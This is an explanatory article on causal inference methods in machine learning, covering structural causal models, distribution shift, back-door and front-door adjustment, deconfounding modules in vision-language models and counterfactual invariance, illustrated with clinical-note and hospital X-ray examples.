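# Causal inference methods for spurious correlations, robustness and fairness in machine learning

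## Causal models and why predictions fail when data change

Machine learning models predict from associations in past data, such as a pattern in an X-ray that tends to occur with pneumonia or a phrase in a review that tends to occur with a low rating. Some of these associations are spurious correlations, which help on the training data but may fail when the data change. When a model relies on an input feature that carries such a correlation, that feature is called a shortcut. Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone changes something, rather than of what tends to occur together. Researchers have used it to address models that lose accuracy in a new hospital or a new year, and models that treat groups of people unfairly.

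### Ordinary training

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input x with a correct label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that make the average error on those examples smallest:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish features that bear on the label from those that merely accompany it, so a model can use either kind to lower the average loss. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that ERM prioritizes an irrelevant feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the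 relevant ones. The average hides the resulting errors. If 95 of every 100 photographs of cows show grass, a classifier that only detects grass finds 95% of the cows and misses every cow on a beach.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from an Indiana hospital network that had supplied no training data. The same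 model scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two training hospitals separately, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score there is imprecise, but a further experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. A roughly tenfold imbalance raised the score on the pooled test data but not on the Indiana data.

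In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that relied on shortcuts lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a new hospital system. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer systems, language-model agents that learn to call a tool because of a cue that has only appeared alongside the need for it.

### A causal model of two hospitals

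A text classifier makes a convenient small example. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, worked with 4,405 clinical notes and wanted to detect drug abuse. The notes came from the University of Washington Medical Center, where 41.1% were positive, and from a database of intensive-care patients, where 19.8% were. Let Z be the hospital, Y the patient's drug abuse, W the words in the note that describe drug use, and S the hospital's house style, such as its headings and abbreviations. A structural causal model (SCM) gives one equation for each variable:

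- Z := N_Z
- Y := f_Y(Z, N_Y)
- S := f_S(Z, N_S)
- W := f_W(Y, N_W)

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left. Each N is noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out, and the standard definition takes the noises to be independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph:

S ← Z → Y → W

Ding and colleagues draw a coarser graph, with arrows from the hospital to the label and to the text as a whole. Splitting the text into W and S shows where the shortcut is.

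An intervention, do(S = s), replaces the equation for S with a fixed value, which removes the arrow from Z into S. Suppose that a note's style always identifies its hospital. Style predicts drug abuse in this collection. Among notes in the Washington style, 41.1% are positive, so P(Y = 1 | S = Washington) = 0.411, compared with 1,411 of 4,405 notes (32.0%) overall. Style has no effect on drug abuse, however, because reformatting a note does not change the patient's history. If an editor reformatted every note in the Washington style, the share of positives would stay at 32.0%, so P(Y = 1 | do(S = Washington)) = 0.320.

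The calculation assumes that changing the equation for S does not change the other three, and most of the hope for causal methods depends on this assumption. Kaddour and colleagues call it the principle of independent mechanisms, while Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call it autonomy or modularity.

### Where non-causal associations come from

In the notes, style and drug abuse are associated because the hospital influences both. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Kaddour and colleagues describe another example, in which a doctor prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthier patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients given the expensive ones will have worse outcomes, because severity affects both the prescription and the outcome.

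Washington had twice the rate of drug abuse, which Ding and colleagues attribute to sampling rather than to any difference between the places. The Washington notes came from patients with chronic pain, and the creators of the dataset deliberately chose many of the training notes to include more risk factors. The arrow from Z to Y therefore reflects how people gathered the data more than it reflects medicine.

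*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) explains that the effect of selecting cases for a dataset depends on which variables the collectors used to choose them. If they chose cases by the input X alone, P(Y | X) stays the same. If they chose by the label Y alone, P(X | Y) stays the same and only the proportions of labels change. Choosing by both is worse, because it creates an association that was not there before. Suppose that half of all notes are long, half concern drug abuse, and the two are unrelated. If an archivist keeps only notes that are long or concern drug abuse, every short note in the archive concerns drug abuse, but only half of the long ones do. This selection bias arises because inclusion is a common effect of a note's length and topic, and looking only at the included notes means conditioning on that effect. An analyst can introduce the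 same bias by controlling for a variable that two others both influence, so adding control variables is not always safe.

Some spurious correlations have no such structure behind them. Two unrelated variables can correlate by chance in a small sample, and Ye and colleagues count this sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation.

### The direction of prediction and the kinds of shift

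Whether a model predicts an effect from its causes (causal prediction) or a cause from its effects (anti-causal prediction) also affects what stays the same when the data change. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduced this distinction to machine learning with the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that reads digits predicts a cause from its effect.

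As a practical test of causal direction, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the input before the label was assigned would have changed the label. Retouching a photograph of a mole does not change a biopsy result, so predicting the biopsy result from the photograph is anti-causal. Retouching could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the photograph, so predicting that verdict is causal. The graph of the clinical notes treats drug abuse as the patient's condition, which makes the task anti-causal, but four medical students assigned the labels by reading the notes, so by this test the task is causal. The direction can be hard to determine when nobody recorded where the labels came from.

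Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism is independent of what goes into it. P(effect | cause) then carries no information about P(cause), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Under that assumption the common kinds of distribution shift separate cleanly:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example | What can be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (causal prediction) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | An older population | Reuse the model, if the training data cover the new cases |
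| Label shift (anti-causal prediction) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease becomes more common | Correct for the new P(Y), if known |
| Concept shift | The rule linking X and Y | No guarantee | Another clinic grades the same scan differently | Relabel some data |

Label shift also changes P(Y | X), but Bayes' rule can correct for the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word "heroin" appears in 60% of positive notes and 5% of negative ones. Where 41.1% of patients are positive, a note containing the word has a 0.89 probability of being positive. Where 19.8% are positive, the probability is 0.75, even though clinicians write the same way. Concept shift can't be corrected like this, and Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed.

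The two-hospital classifier can also fail when the rates of drug abuse within the hospitals change, even if the overall rate and the mix of hospitals stay the same. Because it relies on house style, the classifier then flags the wrong patients, and checking the labels or the hospitals separately would not reveal the change. Ding and colleagues study this case, which they call confounding shift.

### Three levels of question

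The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels. In the form given by Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, they are:

- Association, P(y | x): how common is drug abuse among notes in the Washington style?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how common would it be if every note used that style?
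- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): given what this patient's note contains, what would it have contained had the patient never used drugs?

A model that can answer questions at one level of Pearl's hierarchy can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. For example, sales records do not show how doubling the price would affect sales, because whatever caused past price rises may also have affected sales. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, later formalized the hierarchy. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, which try out actions and learn from the rewards, at the level of intervention.

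Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth the same as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

Computing a counterfactual from an SCM takes three steps. As an example, W is now the number of drug-related terms in a note, with the invented equation W := 3Y + N_W, and a patient with Y = 1 has a note containing five such terms.

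1. Infer the noise from what happened (abduction). Since 5 = 3 + N_W, the noise for this note is 2; perhaps the clinician also wrote up the family's history.
2. Change the variable (action). Replace the equation for Y with Y := 0.
3. Recompute (prediction). W = 0 + 2, so the note would still have had two drug-related terms.

An intervention draws the noise afresh from the whole population instead of inferring it for this patient. If N_W averages 0.5, then do(Y = 0) gives notes with half a term on average, which is correct for patients in general but not for this patient.

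### What data can settle

A causal quantity is identifiable if an analyst can compute it from the available data, given the assumed graph. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. In the example of the doctor with two treatments, the effect of the expensive treatment is identifiable when the records include severity and severity is the only confounder. The analyst then compares patients of equal severity and averages over the severities, which is called back-door adjustment. (A back-door path enters the supposed cause through an arrow pointing into it. The term is unrelated to backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model.) Without severity in the records, the effect is not identifiable, because a useless treatment and a harmful one can produce identical records.

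Wang and colleagues note that even randomized experiments leave counterfactual questions open, and that answering them typically takes stronger and often untestable assumptions. Suppose that in a perfect randomized trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone who would have recovered without it. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

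The causal graph itself may also be impossible to test. Pearl gives an example with three variables, in which Z affects X and Y, and X affects Y. The graph yields a formula for the effect of X, but it has no testable implications, so no data on those three variables could show it to be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues similarly warn that causal learning methods in general rely on assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, that may be impossible to verify from data alone.

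### The case for causal methods

The argument for accepting these assumptions is that mechanisms should stay the same when the data change. If a change alters only one equation, a predictor built on the others keeps working. Pearl makes the strong claim that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, and that methods that stay at the level of association cannot supply it. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) make a more modest case in a later survey, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*. They find that researchers on robustness, fairness and interpretability had independently arrived at similar techniques, and they use Pearl's levels to classify these techniques.

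*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) argues that causal models can reconcile goals that usually compete, such as fairness, robustness and accuracy. A model that can tell spurious paths from valid ones could drop the spurious paths without losing the signal in the valid ones. The paper's example is COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which more often rated Black defendants as high-risk. A causal model might show that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods confounds the score, and correcting for this could make the score both fairer and more accurate. This is a position paper based on a review of other work, and it does not carry out the correction.

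A later version includes a limited test. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, simulate hospital readmissions in which age acts through laboratory values (legitimate), through type of insurance (an unfair proxy) and directly (also unfair), while each hospital adds its own artefacts to the measurements. A fairness penalty applied without the graph reduced accuracy and did not improve robustness. The model that used the graph to drop the unfair and unstable variables scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge did better at a hospital held out from training. The researchers generated all the data from a single SCM, chosen to show the conflict clearly, and gave the causal model the correct graph. They acknowledge that a wrong graph can impose the wrong invariances, and that a graph cannot settle some disputes about fairness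 because they concern values.

In the two-hospital example, the classifier should rely on P(W | Y), the way that drug abuse shows up in a clinician's words, because this relationship is stable. W is an effect of Y, so this differs from the common summary of the causal approach, which is to predict a label from its causes. The only measured cause of Y in the graph is the hospital, and the classifier should not use it because the hospitals' rates will change. Deciding which equations will stay the same requires knowledge of how the data arose. The position of Binkyte and colleagues therefore still needs testing on real data, where the graph is partly guesswork. If it holds, a causal method should beat ERM in a new environment and narrow the gaps between groups, with little loss of accuracy.

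## Adjusting predictions for a confounder

The clinical notes come with a record of the hospital that wrote each one, and a classifier can use that record in training to stop relying on house style. The method is back-door adjustment. For an input x, an outcome y and a confounder z, the formula is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Ordinary prediction uses the same sum, but with weights P(z | x) instead of P(z): P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x). When a text resembles those from one hospital, P(z | x) gives that hospital more weight, so the prediction shifts towards that hospital's disease rate. With P(z), each hospital's weight is the same for every text.

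The formula gives the effect of x on y if z meets the back-door criterion. Nothing in z may be a descendant of x (something that x affects, directly or through other variables), and z must block every path between x and y that has an arrow pointing into x. Setting x from outside then doesn't change the distribution of z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Among cases with the same z, y has the same distribution whether x is set or merely observed, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). The data must also have overlap, meaning that every x occurs with every value of z, because otherwise there are no cases from which to estimate some P(y | x, z).

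Suppose that hospitals A and B supply equally many notes, and that a certain word has these invented figures:

| | Disease rate at A | Disease rate at B | Share of these notes from A | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | 0.7 | 0.3 | 90% | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Word absent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.4 |

The raw rate with the word is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and without it 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. Weighting the hospitals equally gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 with the word and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 without it. The gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10, which is the gap within each hospital. The other 0.32 of the raw gap arose because the word is associated with the hospital.

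Adjustment makes predictions somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, but it limits the error when the data change. In the original data, 66% of notes with the word concern patients with the disease, so a model that predicts 0.5 is off by 0.16. If the hospitals swap disease rates, A has 0.3 with the word and 0.2 without, and B has 0.7 and 0.6. The true rates become 0.34 with the word and 0.56 without. The raw model is then off by 0.32 on both kinds of note, while the adjusted model is still off by 0.16.

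### Text classifiers

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, adapted the formula to classifiers that have the confounder during training but not in use. Their method has four steps:

1. Add two features to each training text, one for each value of z. Set the feature for the text's own z to a number v and the other to 0.
2. Train a logistic regression on the words and the added features, with a penalty on large coefficients. This gives P(y | x, z).
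3. Take P(z) from the frequencies in the training data.
4. For a new text, compute P(y | x, z) for each value of z and average the results with the weights P(z).

The two added features can influence the model despite the presence of some 22,000 words because the regression penalizes large coefficients. If gender predicts the label in the training data, the added features can account for that pattern with little penalty, and the coefficients of words that merely indicate gender shrink. Raising v from 1 to 10 strengthens the adjustment, because the added features can then have the same effect with smaller coefficients. Averaging over z in step 4 can change the probabilities but not the order in which the model ranks two texts, because the regression adds the term for z separately from the terms for the words.

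In one experiment, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They started with 6,000 users, balanced by gender and city, and drew training and test sets in which the share of New Yorkers among the men ranged from 10% to 90%, while the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers stayed fixed. When the correlation between gender and city differed sharply between training and test data, adjustment with strength v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than plain logistic regression. When the correlation was the same, adjustment was about 2 points less accurate. The results depended heavily on the adjustment strength, which is not part of the back-door formula. With v = 1, the 20-point gain fell to about 5 points.

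A cruder remedy is to discard data until all four combinations of gender and city are equally common. It worked about as well on Twitter. On film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film, it did about ten points worse than the other methods, because only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films and balancing the data left little to train on. Across both datasets, adjustment with v = 10 did better than plain logistic regression at 19 levels of shift, did worse at 8 and showed no significant difference at 5.

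In speeches from the Canadian Parliament, the correlation between party and being in government reversed naturally. The task was to tell Liberals from Conservatives by their speeches, and the government changed from Liberal to Conservative between the 36th and 39th Parliaments. In the older data, every Liberal sat on the government side and every Conservative in opposition, so no method could separate the effect of party on language from the effect of being in government or opposition. With only five training examples from the later Parliament, discarding data scored 5 to 15 points higher than the other methods. Adjustment overtook it once the training set included 58 examples from the later Parliament.

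Landeiro and Culotta (2018) also studied gradual shifts in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, a longer version of this work. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with health care as the confounding topic. They trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between topic and party differed by up to 0.4 between training and test data. At that difference, plain logistic regression's F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, at most 1) had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64, and adjustment scored about 0.08 higher.

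Adjustment slightly hurt predictions on Yelp reviews when gender was one of the confounders. A classifier could hardly tell men's reviews from women's, so there was little distortion to remove. In a linear model, the distortion from leaving out a confounder z is its association with the outcome y multiplied by its association with the input x. If either association is near zero, adjusting for z only adds noise.

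### Predicting the confounder

Few datasets record gender, income or ethnicity, so Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, trained a separate classifier to predict the confounder and adjusted for its predictions. Mistakes in these predictions weaken the measured correlation between the confounder z and the label y, which statisticians call attenuation bias. The adjustment therefore removes too little of the confounder's effect.

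Their remedy, correlation matching, starts by estimating the true correlation r from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + V_e / V_z)

V_e is the variance of the errors in the predicted confounder, estimated on separate data where z is known, and V_z is the variance of z. An algorithm then flips individual predicted values of z until their correlation with y is close to r.

When the gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.784, matching made the city classifier's F1 score more stable across levels of shift, cutting its standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021. Dropping the uncertain gender predictions instead cut it only to 0.061. Matching stopped helping when the gender classifier's F1 score was below about 0.65, and at 0.557 it made the city classifier less stable than no correction did (a standard deviation of 0.124 against 0.072).

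### The clinical notes

Ding and colleagues applied the 2016 method to the notes from Washington and the intensive-care database. In their training sets of 2,000 notes, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the intensive-care notes were positive, so the ratio of the intensive-care rate to the Washington rate was 0.4. They varied this ratio from 0 to 10 in test sets of 500 notes, and ran 1,287 settings five times each. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the notes the model ranks highest are positive.

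With features that record only which words occur, the adjusted classifier scored between 0.90 and 0.94, and the unadjusted one between 0.87 and 0.95. When the shift toward positive notes from intensive care was largest, the adjusted classifier scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher. With features from Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a passage into a vector of 384 numbers, it scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher, although both classifiers' scores fell more than with word features as the shift grew.

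Whether adjustment helped depended on which way the ratio shifted. When the ratio fell below 0.4, the unadjusted classifier did better by 0.01 to 0.02, probably because Washington's rate was then even higher relative to intensive care than in training, so the shortcut "Washington style means drug abuse" worked better. The unadjusted classifier is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects the existing pattern to strengthen.

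In a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) examined whether features from larger pretrained models make adjustment unnecessary. They fitted a line to AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio, so a slope of zero means complete stability. In one setting without adjustment, the absolute slope was 0.028 for Sentence-BERT, 0.016 for plain word features and 0.013 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which made Llama 2 only slightly more stable than the word features.

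In another setting, adjustment cut the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005 but had little effect for Llama 2. Ding and colleagues suspect that logistic regression is poorly suited to such features. A word that marks one hospital has its own coefficient, which training can shrink, whereas a pretrained network may spread style and content over the same numbers.

### Is the adjusted figure a causal effect?

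In the two-hospital example, writing the word into every note or deleting it from every note would not change the disease rate, because the disease influences the note, not the reverse. The word occurs in 90% of the notes at A and 10% of those at B, so the overall disease rate is 0.69 at A, 0.21 at B and 0.45 across the two. It would still be 0.45 after either edit, so the formula's values of 0.5 and 0.4 are not the disease rates that the edits would produce, and the difference of 0.10 is not an effect of the word on the disease.

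The formula fails here because z does not meet the back-door criterion. If y causes x, the arrow from y to x is a path into x that conditioning on z cannot block, because no variable lies between y and x on that path. Landeiro and Culotta accept this and use the formula only as a framework for prediction, without attempting a causal interpretation.

The adjusted classifier is still more stable, for a reason that follows from the graph of the clinical notes, S ← Z → Y → W, where S is house style and W the words about drug use. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of drug abuse given everything else are:

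log [P(w | y = 1) / P(w | y = 0)] + log [P(y = 1 | z) / P(y = 0 | z)]

House style drops out because, among notes from one hospital, it carries no information about drug abuse. When the rates within the hospitals change, only the z term changes. A classifier that receives z as a separate feature can assign the unstable part to z and learn stable coefficients for the words. Its probabilities will still be wrong after a shift because the average over z uses the old rates, but the part of its ranking that depends on the words remains valid.

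This argument also applies when some cases are missing from the data. If style always identifies the hospital, no note in the Washington style comes from intensive care, so overlap fails. The regression fills in the missing cases by assuming that its terms are additive. That assumption holds in this graph, but it would fail if the two hospitals used different words for the same drug. The next section discusses another way to pursue this stability, using penalties that push a model's predictions towards independence from the hospital.

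### Front-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment is impossible when nobody recorded the confounder. Front-door adjustment can sometimes replace it if the data include a mediator m that carries all of x's effect on y. The graph is x → m → y, with an unmeasured u that affects both x and y but not m. The derivation applies the back-door idea twice.

- **From x to m.** The only other path between them is x ← u → y ← m. Two arrows meet at y, and such a path stays closed unless the analyst conditions on y. So P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
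- **From m to y.** The path m ← x ← u → y is open, but x is on it and the data include x. Back-door adjustment for x gives P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), where x′ runs over all values of x.

Since x acts on y only through m, chaining the two results gives the effect of x:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

In the earlier example, a doctor gives an expensive treatment to the sicker patients, and the records don't include severity. Suppose that half of the patients receive the treatment and that it works only by bringing a drug to an effective level in the blood, which happens in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients. Among treated patients, 50% recover if the drug reaches an effective level and 30% recover otherwise. Among untreated patients, who are healthier, 80% recover at an effective level and 60% otherwise.

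The raw recovery rates are 46% with the treatment and 64% without it, so the treatment looks harmful. Averaged over both groups of patients, the recovery rate is 65% with an effective drug level and 45% with an ineffective one. The adjusted recovery rates are therefore 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61% with the treatment and 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 45% = 49% without it. The adjustment makes the treatment look beneficial, but it requires that severity affects the drug level only through the choice of treatment, which would often be false in real patients.

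### Attention and learned dictionaries

Researchers in computer vision have built both formulas into neural networks. They usually do this with attention, which compares a query vector with a set of stored vectors, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average. A sum over z with weights P(z) is also a weighted average, so it resembles attention if the stored vectors represent the values of a confounder.

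Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020), in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, study programs that describe photographs. They identify the dataset used to pretrain the image network as a confounder. The network groups all apples together and most captions mention red apples, so the program describes a green apple as red. Because the pretraining data are no longer available at the captioning stage, they use the front-door formula. Their mediator is a set of 9,590 simple facts, such as "apple is red", from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge. They treat the keywords used to look up those facts as another confounder and apply back-door adjustment to them.

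Computing the sums exactly would take a huge number of passes through the network, so the method uses two approximations. The first moves the average inside the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities, so that one pass is enough. This can be inaccurate. If two equally common groups have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the correct average is 0.745, but averaging the scores first gives 0.91. The second replaces all possible image features with a dictionary of K vectors learned from the training set. The weight on entry x_k is softmax(x_k · h), where the vector h summarizes the caption so far.

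The additions improved an existing captioning model. Its CIDEr-D score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 125.3 to 126.9 with a back-door module, to 127.6 with a front-door module and to 128.2 with the full method. A measure of how often captions mention absent objects fell from 13.7 to 10.2, and accuracy on gender words rose from 0.81 to 0.90. Part of the gain came from the extra knowledge, since adding the ConceptNet facts without any causal adjustment raised the CIDEr-D score to 126.5. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the CIDEr-D score does not measure how well the model works on images from other sources.

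A more basic problem is that the image can still influence the captioning model's weights, a dependence that the intervention should have removed. The back-door formula uses the weights P(z), which must not depend on the input. The model's weights depend on h, however, and the decoder that produces h also takes in the averaged features of the image.

*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared weights equal to the frequencies of the confounder z with attention weights, in an agent that follows written directions through buildings. The confounders were 74 classes of keyword and 50 types of room, which a vision model had labelled. The network module was a sum, f(x, z) = f_x(x) + f_z(z), so averaging over z gives f_x(x) plus the weighted average of f_z(z). With frequency weights, that average is the same vector for every input. Adding it is like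 adding a constant term to a regression, and cannot remove a spurious correlation from any particular input. With attention weights, the added vector varies with the input, but the weights are no longer P(z).

The results from buildings absent from the training data fit this analysis:

| Back-door weights for text | Back-door weights for images | Front-door module | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
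| None | None | No | 75.27% |
| None | None | Yes | 76.50% |
| Frequency | Frequency | Yes | 75.22% |
| Frequency | Attention | Yes | 76.59% |
| Attention | Frequency | Yes | 77.82% |
| Attention | Attention | Yes | 75.95% |

Weighting both text and images by frequency follows the formula most closely, but it performed worse than using no back-door module. Wang and colleagues chose attention for text and frequencies for images because that combination scored best. *Causality-based Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) reports the same preference and suggests that attention may interfere with the original image features. Choosing the weights by accuracy is reasonable engineering, but the causal graph does not explain why text and images would need different weights.

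Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, arguing that attention can be equivalent to back-door adjustment. They train detectors for cars, people and other objects on clear daytime scenes and test them in fog, rain and darkness. Their network attends to learned vectors called prompts. They split the matrix of attention weights into components ordered by size, call the largest ones causal and the small ones spurious, and equate the sum of the largest components with the back-door average. They acknowledge that this equality holds only if the learned representation already matches the "causal subspace".

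The argument does not show that large components are causal, since a strong shortcut should produce a large component too. Li and colleagues' own experiment shows that shortcuts can be strong. When they raised the share of trucks that were white from 75% to 90%, precision on trucks fell by 21% on test images without that bias.

The detector works well, with a mean average precision of 60.7 over five weather conditions, compared with 34.2 for the baseline. Most of the improvement came from switching to DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, which gave 54.3 without any prompts. Replacing cross-attention with addition lowered precision by 2.4 points.

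### What the data still identify

Accuracy rises in all of this work, but a module can raise accuracy just by adding parameters or useful knowledge. *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference* (2024) found that even a randomly initialized dictionary beat the base model, and took this as evidence that random dictionaries also reduce bias. Extra capacity is a simpler explanation. In *Dual Causal Inference* (2026), on answering questions about medical images, replacing the learned dictionaries with random ones cut accuracy on one dataset from 82.5% to 76.5%. The dictionaries' contents evidently mattered there, but they could have been useful without representing confounders.

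Identification is harder to justify. If a network computes z from the input x, for example by assigning each image to a cluster, then z is a descendant of x, and the back-door criterion forbids adjusting for it. Because x determines z, P(y | x, z) equals P(y | x) for the image's own cluster, and there are no data for any other cluster. Yang and colleagues describe a case of this problem when they write that, with good pretraining, the probability of the concept "apple" given a picture of an apple is about 1. The formula would then need the caption for that same picture under the concept "banana", which no training example contains.

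Learned dictionaries also lack the per-example values of z that made the text classifiers work. Landeiro and Culotta trained with each text's own value, which shrank the coefficients of the misleading words. The attention modules average over the whole dictionary during both training and use, so they never compare examples that share a value of z. Some designs depart further from the formula. In *DeVLBert* (2020), the weights on the confounders depend on y, the word the model is trying to predict. *ViD* (2026) claims to block back-door paths without observing the confounder, by masking connections inside the network. Masking changes how information flows through a trained model, but the confounder had already affected how the data were generated.

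A learned mediator has a similar problem. If m is a fixed function of x, the front-door formula needs P(y | m, x′) for inputs x′ that never produce that m. The formula also assumes that the hidden confounder affects m only through x, which is hard to defend when the network learned m from the confounded data. Yang and colleagues reject some earlier mediators for these reasons and take their facts from an outside database instead. However, the attention that selects among those facts is still trained on the same captions.

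When z and m are both learned from x and y alone, the data determine only P(y | x), so two networks that fit the training set equally well could give different values for P(y | do(x)). Outside information can help. Landeiro and Culotta also predicted their confounder from the text, but they could measure the prediction errors because they knew the gender of a separate set of users. Proxies for a hidden confounder can also help under further assumptions, discussed in a later section.

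Researchers could test the causal claim for attention modules by resampling data to create a known confounder, as in the Twitter experiment. They could then compare the module's predictions with those of the back-door formula computed from the recorded confounder. The test should also include a module of equal size with a random dictionary, to separate any deconfounding from the effect of extra parameters.

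## Penalties that make a model ignore an irrelevant feature

Back-door adjustment gives the classifier the confounder as an extra input during training. Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss, which grows when the predictions depend on a feature the analyst considers irrelevant. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) found that the causal graph determines which kind of dependence to penalize.

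They started from stress tests, in which a tester edits an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Let Z be the irrelevant feature, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had Z been z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′ (ignoring cases of probability zero):

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Veitch and colleagues give an example for each direction of prediction:

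- **Review helpfulness (causal).** The label Y is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review, X is the text and Z is its sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.
- **Film ratings (anti-causal).** Y is the star rating that a reviewer gives, X is the review and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. Replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant should not change the predicted rating.

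Analysts cannot tell from ordinary data whether a predictor meets this definition. The definition compares each review with the one its writer would have written if the film had been of a different genre, and a dataset contains only the actual review. However, invariance has consequences that analysts can check in such data.

### What invariance implies in observed data

Let X⊥ be the part of the text that Z does not affect. An invariant predictor can depend only on X⊥. The causal graph implies how X⊥ relates to Z and Y, so we don't need to identify which words belong to X⊥. Veitch and colleagues derive this relationship for three cases.

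**In the anti-causal graph, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.** Among reviews with the same star rating, X⊥ varies only for reasons unrelated to genre. Across all reviews, it can still be associated with genre, for instance because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror.

**In a causal graph with confounding but no selection, f(X) is independent of Z.** Suppose book buyers write more positive reviews than clothes buyers and also vote more generously. Sentiment and votes are then associated, even if sentiment has no effect on votes. Let X⊥ be the quality of the writing, and suppose both kinds of buyer write equally well.

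Better writing earns more votes but is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so a predictor that uses only writing quality is independent of sentiment. Among reviews with the same number of votes, the negative ones come more often from clothes buyers and had to be better written to earn those votes. Quality and sentiment are therefore associated given Y, so an invariant predictor can violate the conditional requirement.

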